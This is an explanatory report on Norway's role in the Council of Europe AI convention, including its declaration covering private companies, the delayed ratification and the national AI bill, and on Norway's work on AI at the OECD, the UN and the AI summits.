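# Norway's international AI policy and the Council of Europe convention on AI

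## What did Norway sign in Vilnius, and what part did it play in writing the treaty?

The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty open to states in Europe and beyond. States that join it agree to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Norway signed the convention in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and declared the same day that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies as well as public bodies. Norway had not ratified the convention by late October 2026.

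The convention is one part of Norway's international AI policy. Norway has also worked on AI at the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies), the United Nations and a series of AI summits. In September 2026, Norway and Finland jointly called for control of the most advanced AI models. Of these, only the convention is a treaty.

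### The Council of Europe, the EU and Norway

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union (EU), though every EU country belongs to both. Norway was one of the ten states that founded it in London in May 1949, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Innsats for demokrati, rettsstat og menneskerettigheter i Europa* (2025), a white paper to parliament on Norway's work in the organisation. Governments run the Council through a Committee of Ministers, national parliamentarians meet in a Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against member states. Much of the organisation's work is writing conventions. Members must join a few of these, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, but can choose whether to join the others, including the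 AI convention.

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which also covers Iceland and Liechtenstein. It adopts the market's laws without a vote on them. At the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, it negotiates as a full member, but the ministry worries that this advantage is shrinking. As the EU's powers grow, the European Commission (the EU's executive) speaks for the member countries on more subjects, or EU law obliges them to coordinate. The ministry cites the AI talks as a recent example. If four more countries joined the EU, its members would make up two thirds of the Council of Europe. The ministry wrote that Norway will make clear that it wants countries outside the EU to have real influence when the organisation writes new rules. Norway can press this point when it chairs the Council of Europe from May to November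 2028, and the ministry lists AI as a possible theme.

### Norway at the negotiating table

In its explanatory report to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the text to a paper that a preparatory committee finished in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers then instructed a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to draft a convention based on the organisation's human rights standards and "conducive to innovation". The ministers also allowed the EU and interested states from outside Europe to take part. Eleven non-member states joined the 46 members in the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Talks began in September 2022, according to the German news report *EU signs AI convention* (heise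 online), and the Committee of Ministers adopted the finished text on 17 May 2024.

Norway's delegation was small. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the committee's third full meeting, in January 2023, names one Norwegian, Anette Ødelien, a legal adviser in the legislation department of the Ministry of Justice and Public Security. Ødelien also attended the tenth meeting in March 2024, two months before the treaty was adopted, with Inga Helene Gundersen and Tonje Meinich from the same ministry. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for that meeting names fourteen people for Britain, nine for Switzerland and one for Sweden. Iceland, which would sign alongside Norway, sent nobody to either meeting.

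In its white paper, the foreign ministry says Norway took an active part in the talks. Neither the white paper nor the two lists show what the Norwegian delegates argued for or who signed for Norway, so the declaration on private companies is the firmest evidence of a Norwegian position.

### The signing, and what a signature does

Norway was one of ten parties that signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, the Council of Europe announced. The others were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. The convention opened for signature just before a meeting of justice ministers on accountability for crimes in Ukraine, according to the Council of Europe's *Justice Ministers discuss accountability for crimes committed in Ukraine*.

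Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, signed for the EU, and its member countries did not sign separately. Only two of the eight Nordic and Baltic states, Norway and Iceland, signed in their own names, because the other six (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden) are in the EU. Lithuania hosted the signing but is not among the 21 signatories listed in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

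By signing, a state signals that it intends to join the convention. To become a party, it must ratify by depositing a document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General that expresses its consent to be bound (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified and a further three months have passed. The same wait applies to each state that ratifies later. If the convention were already in force and Norway deposited its document on 10 January, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would bind Norway from 1 May, the first day of the following month. Until Norway ratifies, its declaration about private companies is a statement of what it intends to do as a party.

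### What the convention asks of a state that joins

The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took this definition from the OECD's of November 2023 and meant it to exclude simpler software that only follows rules people have written. The convention covers activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

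The convention places duties on states, which must give them effect among public agencies and companies through their own law and practice. Many of the obligations are to "adopt or maintain measures", so a state whose existing law already meets such an obligation need not pass a new one. The measures must match the severity and probability of the harm. According to the explanatory report, the convention is meant to make the human rights that states must already protect effective where AI is involved, and it creates no new ones.

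Under the general obligations in Chapter II, a state must keep AI activities consistent with its human rights commitments. It must seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice. It must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

Chapter III adds seven deliberately general principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Transparency, for example, includes identifying AI-generated content, but each state chooses the method. Under safe innovation, states are only "called upon" to enable supervised settings where developers can test new systems.

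Chapter IV, on remedies, is more concrete. States must ensure that relevant information about any system that can significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. People must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority, and states must seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

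Chapter V requires each state to have a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks throughout an AI system's life. Where appropriate, the framework must take into account the views of those whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, but each state must assess whether some call for a moratorium or a ban. Under Chapter VI, states are to carry all this out without discrimination, with attention to children and people with disabilities, and with public consultation on important questions.

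The convention relies on the parties themselves for follow-up. They meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations, and each party reports within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have at least one independent domestic oversight body with adequate powers and resources. The treaty provides for no court or fines, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention's effect for a person in Norway would therefore depend on Norwegian law and oversight bodies.

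Two of the closing provisions matter particularly to Norway. Article 34 forbids reservations (statements by which a state exempts itself from parts of a treaty), with one exception for federal states. Norway is not a federation, so it must accept the articles as written, and its main choice is the one about private companies. Article 27 lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers, and extends this to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". Those parties could come to include Norway, which adopts EU law through the EEA.

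### National security, defence and research

The convention treats security, defence and research differently, and the differences are easy to miss.

The convention excludes national defence entirely, in wording the drafters borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding statute. For national security, the exclusion is optional. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities are still expected to respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary police work, such as using a system to help detectives look for burglars. A security service could use similar software against foreign spies without the convention's duties on documentation and risk assessment. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the convention still covers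 the civilian ones.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, it must in principle comply, and so must the way its makers designed and developed it.

The security clause drew objections during the talks. ECNL (2023), a group that works on the law governing civil society, argued that a blanket exception was unnecessary because human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights for national security, provided the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The drafters' explanatory report accepts this premise and states that security measures that interfere with rights must still meet those tests. A state may drop the AI-specific requirements for documentation, testing and reporting. Norway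 would remain answerable to the European Court of Human Rights for what its security services did, but it could be harder for anyone to find out that an AI system had played a role. Norway's declaration does not address the security clause.

### The dispute over private companies

How far the treaty should apply to the private sector was an issue from early on. After the committee's second meeting, in autumn 2022, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) told its member companies in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that it would pay particular attention to this question and to the treaty's relation to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The US and the EU still differed in emphasis on the day of the signing. The US State Department (2024) presented the convention as a shared baseline for AI activities "by governments", while the EU's diplomatic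 service (EEAS), in *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), described letting private companies meet the same objectives by other means as a way to allow responsible innovation.

The compromise is in Article 3. Under paragraph 1(a), every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies that act on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a public service under contract. For all other private activity, paragraph 1(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and to declare how it will do so. A party can either apply Chapters II to VI to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, these can include administrative and voluntary measures, without new legislation. States make the declaration when they sign or ratify, and can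 change it at any time.

When Norway signed, it declared in one sentence that it "shall apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to the activities of private actors. The declaration makes no exception for any industry or size of company, and names no law to implement those principles and obligations.

Ukraine chose the other option when it signed in May 2025, declaring that it would use other appropriate measures, without specifying them. The EU made its declaration when it ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. Like Norway, it applies Chapters II to VI to private companies, but it does so "through the implementation of" the AI Act and refers to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It adds that other EU law may contribute. The Commission had already planned, in its proposal to sign (available on EU Monitor), for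 the declaration to wait until the EU concluded the treaty.

Norway's wording is broader on paper than the EU's, but it gives less detail about how Norway would carry it out. The AI Act shows what the EU's promise amounts to. Norway will have no comparable text until a Norwegian law or a ratification proposal supplies the details.

The Dutch register shows no declaration from any of the other 18 signatories, including Iceland, Britain and the United States. They may still make one when they ratify, so its absence does not yet show what they will choose.

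### The charge that the text is too weak

The most authoritative complaint came from the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). In April 2024 it unanimously adopted an opinion that welcomed the treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as PACE recalled on the day of the signing. The committee that prepared the opinion wanted the Assembly to call on all member states to recognise, when they ratified, that the obligations apply in full to private companies. Norway did so in a declaration five months later, when it signed the treaty, rather than waiting until ratification.

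Lawyers and campaigners went further. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the unclear rule for the private sector makes the law less predictable, and that this is a serious flaw because private companies develop and deploy so much AI. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, objected in May 2024 that states could choose between soft measures and binding laws, heise online reported. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had warned towards the end of the talks that the convention could become a "missed opportunity".

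The Council of Europe's Secretary General at the time, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called the result "a strong and balanced text". The explanatory report, which gives a fuller reply, says that every party must address private-sector risks and that merely acknowledging a risk is not enough. The drafters justified the flexibility in how parties do so by pointing to the negotiating states' different legal systems and the variety of settings in which people use AI. They expect states that choose other measures to develop their approaches over time, as their regulation of the private sector evolves.

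This answers part of the complaint, since there is a binding duty and the declarations make each state's choice public. The drafters hope that states will tighten their approach, but there is no deadline for doing so, and any state, including Norway, can amend its declaration to loosen its approach as easily as to tighten it. Critics also pointed to the generality of the duties themselves, which full application does not fix. A Norwegian government could apply every chapter to private companies and still decide that much of its existing law already met the standard.

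### A welfare office and a bank

The explanatory report mentions the use of AI to distribute welfare benefits and to assess creditworthiness. For example, a Norwegian welfare office could use a system that scores benefit applications and recommends which to refuse, while a private bank uses a similar system to score loan applications. The same woman could apply to both and be turned down by both.

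Once Norway is a party, Article 3(1)(a) covers the welfare office regardless of what Norway has declared. If the system can significantly affect the applicant's human rights, for example because it may discriminate by sex or ethnic origin, Norway must have measures for the office to document its use of the system. She must be able to get enough information to contest the refusal, and to complain to a competent authority. Norway's risk framework must cover the system for as long as the office uses it. These rules would still apply to the office if it hired a software company to run the scoring.

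The bank acts on its own behalf, so Article 3(1)(b) applies. Under Norway's declaration, the state owes her the same things as in the welfare case: documentation, information she can use, a way to complain and a risk framework that covers the bank. Norway might meet these obligations with new rules on AI, or with data protection, equality and banking law if those go far enough. She could not rely on the declaration alone against the bank, and would need a Norwegian rule that gave effect to it.

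If Norway had chosen "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did, it would still have to address the risk that the bank's system discriminates. It could use guidance from the financial supervisor, or a voluntary code for banks backed by existing discrimination law. She might then get an explanation that let her challenge the score, if the code provided for one and her bank followed it. The convention's specific requirements on information and complaints would not apply to her loan.

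## Has Norway ratified the treaty, and what would ratification change?

Norway has signed the convention but not ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention is therefore not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members. Fifteen members have signed, including Norway, and all are outside the EU.

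The Dutch register contradicts websites that say Norway has ratified the convention and that the convention took effect in November 2025. No country or organization ratified it before May 2026, so it could not have taken effect in 2025.

Ratification would bind Norway once the convention is in force, but it is less clear how much Norwegian law would have to change.

### Why ratification is waiting for the AI bill

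Norway plans to carry the EU's AI Act into national law through a short Norwegian AI bill. From 30 June to 30 September 2025, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance consulted on a draft of the bill and on whether Norway should ratify the convention. The ministry assumed that the bill would be enough for both the Act and the convention, with no other changes to Norwegian law. Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a reply to the consultation by six legal scholars, describes the ministry's reasoning.

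The ministry thought that Norwegian law already met much of what the convention requires. Public agencies must follow the Public Administration Act and the laws of their own sector whatever technology they use. The ministry thought these laws already largely imply that people can complain about a decision and get information about it. But it also found obligations in the convention that Norwegian law does not meet in every situation. Its examples were an effective way for affected people to complain to an authority (Article 14) and a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine (Article 15). The AI Act has provisions on both, in Articles 85 and 50 respectively.

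Norway cannot ratify with reservations about the articles that its law does not yet satisfy. Under its constitution, parliament must also consent before a treaty that requires new legislation can bind the country. Passing the AI bill before ratifying would close the gaps the ministry found. But the convention does not require Norway to use the AI Act, so in principle parliament could close them sooner with a separate law.

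### What the replies said

Most of the replies that mentioned the convention were favourable to it. NIM's *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the reply of the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution, supported both the bill and ratification. Juristforbundet's *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, from an association of more than 24,000 lawyers, judges and law students, also supported both. It urged Norway to ratify as soon as possible, because the convention would add a general framework of values to the EU's detailed rules and show other countries that Norway wants to lead on trustworthy AI. LDO (2025), the reply of the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, supported ratification too.

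The Oslo scholars objected to the ministry's claim that the bill would be enough, and called the ministry's assessment of the convention inadequate. Their argument starts from the purpose of the AI Act, which is to harmonise the rules of a market. The Act mostly places duties on those who develop and use AI systems, and gives few rights to the people those systems affect.

The most relevant of those rights are in Articles 26(11) and 86 of the AI Act. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision. But these rights cover only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education, with an exception for critical infrastructure. They do not cover the products in Annex I, which include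 medical devices. If a hospital used a medical AI system to help decide on a patient's treatment, the patient could have no right under either article to be told about it or to have the decision explained.

The convention has no such list, and Article 14 applies to any AI system that can significantly affect human rights. The Oslo scholars add that a right to complain does not meet the convention's standard if the complainant has no right to information about the system. They accept that existing Norwegian law might cover public agencies' use of AI, but say that relying on interpretation leaves people's rights unclear and unpredictable. They want the ministry to reassess what the convention requires and review each sector's laws, which could mean creating new rights.

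The ministry had written that the AI Act leaves only limited room for national adaptation. The scholars agree that the Act aims at full harmonisation, but believe Norway could still restrict AI in particular sectors or give affected people more rights. They mention that Italy has used the available room to specify the rules further.

The two texts clearly differ, at least in scope, and the scholars are right that the ministry cannot treat the AI Act as a substitute for the convention. But Norway would not necessarily breach the convention by ratifying it, because existing law counts towards compliance, and Norwegian patients already have rights to information and complaint under health law. The ministry would need to check whether those rights cover the part an AI system played in a decision. The scholars ask for that review in their letter but do not carry it out.

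The convention also requires independent oversight with adequate resources. The ministry proposed that Nkom, the national communications authority, coordinate supervision of the AI Act. NIM thought the choice was well reasoned. Juristforbundet also supported it but doubted that Nkom had the capacity. It wanted the government to find out how many lawyers with technical knowledge the supervisory bodies could call on.

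### A flat-hunter outside the high-risk list

The welfare and bank systems described earlier are both on the AI Act's high-risk list, so they are fairly easy cases for the ministry. A harder case would be a large private landlord that uses AI to rank people who apply for flats. The system predicts from their messages and rental history how much trouble they will be as tenants, but does not assess their credit. An employee then picks someone near the top. Suppose the system ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower, and a woman with such a name keeps being turned down.

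Annex III includes credit scoring but not this kind of ranking. The AI Act would therefore give her no right to be told about the system or to get an explanation. She could complain to the supervisory authority, but the landlord might not have broken any rule in the Act.

Under the convention, her protection depends on how the system can affect her rights. Discrimination in access to housing is serious enough that Article 14 would plausibly apply, and Norway has declared that it will apply the article to private companies. Norway would then owe her the same protection it would owe the bank's loan applicant.

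The bill would not give her all this, though other Norwegian law would give her some of it. Discrimination law forbids the landlord to reject her because of her ethnic origin, and she can complain to the Anti-Discrimination Tribunal. Data protection law lets her ask what personal data the landlord holds. But its strictest rules on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, and the landlord would argue that an employee made the choice. She might therefore be able to complain but not find out how the system ranked her. In her case, the ministry's assumption holds only if the courts interpret data protection law broadly or Norway adds a duty to inform her.

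Juristforbundet gives a more everyday example, in which a public agency exports case data to an ordinary spreadsheet program, which is not a high-risk system. If an AI function in the program used the data to train the supplier's models, the risk to the people in those cases would rise sharply, and the agency's staff might not know. Data protection law would also apply here, but it is of limited use if nobody notices how the data is being used. The association suggests that companies selling software to the public sector should have to disclose its AI functions, how these use data and whether the customer can switch them off, regardless of the software's risk class. This duty would also help Norway meet the convention's documentation requirement.

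### Police use of AI

Ratification could matter more for the police, because the EEA agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation. Some of the AI Act's rules on law enforcement therefore need not apply in Norway. These include limits on using profiles to predict whether someone will commit a crime, sorting people by biometric data, and using live facial recognition in public places.

The ministry saw no need for new legislation on these bans. Norwegian police need a clear legal basis for methods as intrusive as predictive profiling and live facial recognition, and no statute provides one. The ministry also concluded that the convention does not require rules on police AI as detailed as those in the AI Act. The Oslo scholars largely agreed with the ministry's account of current law, but suggested writing the bans into Norwegian law to make them clearer. NIM noted that both the convention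 and the European Convention on Human Rights may limit what the police can do where the AI Act does not apply.

The present protection against live facial recognition lasts only until parliament gives the police a legal basis to use it. If parliament did so, the AI convention would not necessarily forbid the practice. Norway would still have to assess the risks and give the people affected a way to complain, unless the use fell under the national security exception.

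### Where the bill stands

The government originally planned for the AI law to take effect from late summer 2026, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). In August 2026 Karianne Tung, then the minister responsible, said the government aimed to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027. She added that progress would depend partly on talks with the EU about bringing the AI Act into the EEA agreement.

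In a December 2024 note reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the ministry explained that Norway must adopt the AI Act as it stands, apart from adaptations that the two sides agree on in those talks. One difficulty is that the Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, so Norway would be giving authority to a body of a union it does not belong to. The ministry wrote that Norway would prioritize quick implementation, but two years later Europalov still lists no decision to include the Act in the EEA agreement.

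Meanwhile, the EU adopted amendments to the Act on 8 July 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (AKOS, 2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments give companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules, strengthen the AI Office and ban some practices involving AI-generated content, according to De Smedt's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), which describes the political agreement reached that spring. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a briefing on the proposals by the law firm CMS, gives the latest starting dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

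Norway opened a consultation on these amendments on 30 October 2026. Teige (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that Torgeir Micaelsen, now the minister, expects simpler requirements and more opportunities for businesses to test new products. According to the ministry's paper, the EU postponed because technical standards, guidance and national supervision were taking longer than expected. The consultation does not itself change any Norwegian rules. There is no sign that either the AI bill or a proposal to ratify the convention has reached parliament, and the timetable Tung gave in August mentioned only the bill.

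Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The ministry was counting on this duty to meet Article 15 of the convention, but because of the delay it does not yet apply in Norway. Norwegian companies must still follow it for systems used in the EU. Digi.no quotes Tung as saying that data protection, criminal and copyright law apply to AI in the meantime.

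If Norway adopts the EU's new dates for the AI Act and ratifies the convention in 2027, the convention could bind it before the Act's high-risk rules on documentation and risk management take effect. Norway would then have to show that its other laws met the convention's requirements. If the EU later weakened the Act, the EEA agreement would put Norway under pressure to accept the amendments, but its duties under the convention would stay the same and limit how far it could follow the EU.

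### What the signature requires in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Norway is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but treats most of its rules as customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty.

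This is a weak obligation. It might stop Norway from passing a law that denied people any remedy against decisions made with AI, but it does not require Norway to pass the AI bill, meet a deadline for ratification or start applying the convention to companies. Until Norway ratifies and the convention takes effect, the woman looking for a flat would have to rely on Norway's existing discrimination and data protection law.

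## What has Norway supported at the OECD, the UN and the AI summits?

Most of the AI texts that Norway has backed in other international forums are joint statements that dozens of governments endorsed. Norway's endorsement shows that it agreed with a text, but not whether it helped write it. Speeches by Norwegian ministers and officials are better evidence of what Norway wanted, but there are fewer of them.

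### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD researches economic and social policy and agrees common standards for its members. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The recommendation commits governments politically but not legally. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also makes five policy recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market.

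Norway adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI as a member of the organisation. The OECD changed the recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made wider revisions in May 2024. Under the 2024 version, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The revision also dealt with misuse and disinformation, and explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability for the first time. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists Norway among the countries that the revised principles cover.

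The recommendation and the convention share a definition of an AI system and some of the same provisions, but the recommendation is not legally binding. Under the OECD principles, the bank that turned down the loan applicant in the earlier example should give her information that lets her challenge the result. But the principles give her no right against the bank, and Norway would break no law if the bank ignored them. Once the convention binds Norway, the state must make sure that she can get the information.

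Norway joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) through the OECD. Fifteen members founded GPAI in 2020 to promote responsible AI through work by governments and outside experts. GPAI listed 29 members, including Denmark and Sweden but not Norway, Finland or Iceland, before it and the OECD combined their AI work in July 2024. Under a concept note from GPAI (2024), every OECD country became a member at the launch, with the same standing as existing members, so Norway did not have to apply. The OECD (2024) put the initial membership at 44. It has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

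GPAI's members agree a work programme, approve reports, admit new countries and nominate experts to a network of more than 500 people, but GPAI cannot regulate AI. Members decide by consensus, which formally gives Norway as much say as the United States. However, a smaller steering group prepares the decisions, and the one planned for the rest of 2024 included Switzerland, Slovenia and Colombia but no Nordic country. There is little evidence of how Norway has used its membership to influence GPAI's work.

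### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on AI and set up bodies to study and discuss it, but it cannot make AI law for its members. It adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024 without a vote. Norway and every other member state accepted it, so its adoption doesn't show how strongly Norway supported it.

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. One commitment, according to the UN, was to create an independent scientific panel on AI. Governments then had to negotiate how the panel and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would work.

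Norway took part in those talks jointly with the other Nordic countries. On 19 February 2025, the Swedish ambassador Andrés Jato spoke for Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). Speaking together gives five small countries more influence, but it makes Norway's own contribution harder to identify. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

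The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. The panel summarises existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in annual reports and shorter briefs, and presents its findings to the Dialogue. No Norwegian is on it, judging by the list of members' countries published by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Finland's Anna Korhonen, a professor at the University of Cambridge, is a member, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The members are experts recommended by the Secretary-General and do not represent their governments, so a Norwegian member would not have given Norway's government a vote.

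The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The co-chairs' summary records wide interest in narrowing the gap between countries with and without access to AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. The Dialogue lets governments and others compare approaches, so the summary does not commit Norway to anything.

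Norway's part in Geneva is poorly documented. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that the EU spoke there on behalf of its member states. These include Denmark, Finland and Sweden but not Norway, which had to speak for itself or with others.

Norway spoke on its own behalf when preparations began for the second Dialogue. Merete Fjeld Brattested, its ambassador to the UN, made a statement at the first informal consultations on 19 November 2026, according to the Permanent Mission of Norway to the UN. Two months earlier, Norway and Finland had jointly called for control of frontier AI models at the UN.

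### The AI summits

Host governments organise the AI summits separately from the UN. Countries can choose whether to endorse the summit declarations, which are not binding. The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

Norway's recorded participation in the AI summits begins with Paris. The Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025) mentions the earlier British summit but not whether Norway attended. It calls Norwegian participation in international AI discussions "more important than ever".

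Tung, then the digitalisation minister, brought a Norwegian business delegation to the summit. Norway also used the summit to work with several of the other forums. Tung met with GPAI before it opened, and was then due to meet the UN's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, the OECD's director for science and technology, Jerry Sheehan, and ministers from Iceland and the Netherlands. Other events on the programme covered children's online safety, children's development, and women in technology. The delegation also planned to visit Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models.

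Norway signed the final statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to the summit's published list of signatories. The statement committed Norway to general aims, such as advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides between countries (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also supported a global dialogue on AI governance and warned against a few companies dominating the market, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Most of Europe, including France, was among the 58 countries and other signatories, as were the EU, China and India. Two of Norway's closest allies, the United States and Britain, did not sign.

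In Paris, Norway also joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a French initiative with two UN bodies to limit AI's environmental impact and keep the subject on the agenda of later summits. Tung wanted Norway to adopt AI faster but pointed out that AI uses a lot of energy, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025). The other countries taking part were Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The ministry announced no Norwegian funding or target for energy use.

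A year later, Tung attended the New Delhi summit. Norway was one of the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed its declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the declaration as a nonbinding agreement on inclusive, human-centred AI. Tung told an Indian news agency that Norway was keen to work with India on ethical and inclusive AI, and praised India's efforts to bring more people online (Asianet Newsable, 2026). In an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, she compared AI to a knife that can butter bread or kill, and called for global standards that balance innovation with ethics and public safety.

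### How Norway's priorities have developed

Human rights have been Norway's most constant theme. Before the Paris summit, Tung promised to argue for democratic values and basic rights in talks on international AI rules. In March 2026, Marte Ingul, a state secretary (deputy minister) in the same ministry, expanded on this in a speech to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The group supports the principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's leadership.

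In *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ingul (2026) called human dignity the point of AI and spoke at length about fraud. Ingul said that criminals use AI to deceive people in countries with high trust and many digital services, which also damages trust in government. Ingul acknowledged the complaint that different national rules are costly for global platforms, but argued that platforms should not be held less accountable, because they have both the technical means and the responsibility to act against fraud.

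Ingul also offered other countries a model to copy, a programme in which the Norwegian Data Protection Authority supervises companies as they test real AI systems and then publishes the lessons. Ingul wanted the Hiroshima group to share practical tools and failures in the same way, since "principles without implementation are decoration". That criticism applies to much of what Norway has endorsed at the summits. It is also a fair standard for judging Norway's record at home, where the government has not yet put its AI bill to parliament.

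At the UN's labour conference in Geneva in June 2026, Norway's labour minister, Kjersti Stenseng, argued that AI should support human abilities and that workers should share fairly in the gains from higher productivity. In the statement, published by the Permanent Mission of Norway, she also called for employers and workers to discuss how they introduce the technology.

Norway has supported broad aims on AI access for poorer countries but has set out little policy of its own. The Paris and New Delhi declarations both favour spreading the benefits of AI more widely. When Norway hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm in 2025, Tung joined a session on how small states and start-ups can use AI, whose speakers included Esther Kunda, a senior Rwandan official, according to Digital Watch's *Large Models and Small Player Leveraging AI in Small States and Startups*. But Norway is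 small and rich, and its concerns differ from those of a country that lacks the computing power to train or run models. Norway's backing for wider access would mean more if it came with money, computing power or training.

Norway later made the safety of the most capable models a clear priority. The ministry's two announcements from Paris in 2025 discussed rights, jobs, public services and energy, but not the risk that people could lose control of such models. In the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Governments of Canada and Norway, 2026), the two countries agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed for safety from the start. The statement followed a meeting in New Delhi between Tung and Canada's AI minister, and it set no budget or timetable. In September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre personally took up the subject in the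 initiative with Finland's president (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

The change also gives Norway more reason to work through the UN. China signed the Paris statement but belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so agreements made in those two bodies cannot cover all the countries that develop the most capable models. The UN includes both China and the United States, but its large membership makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

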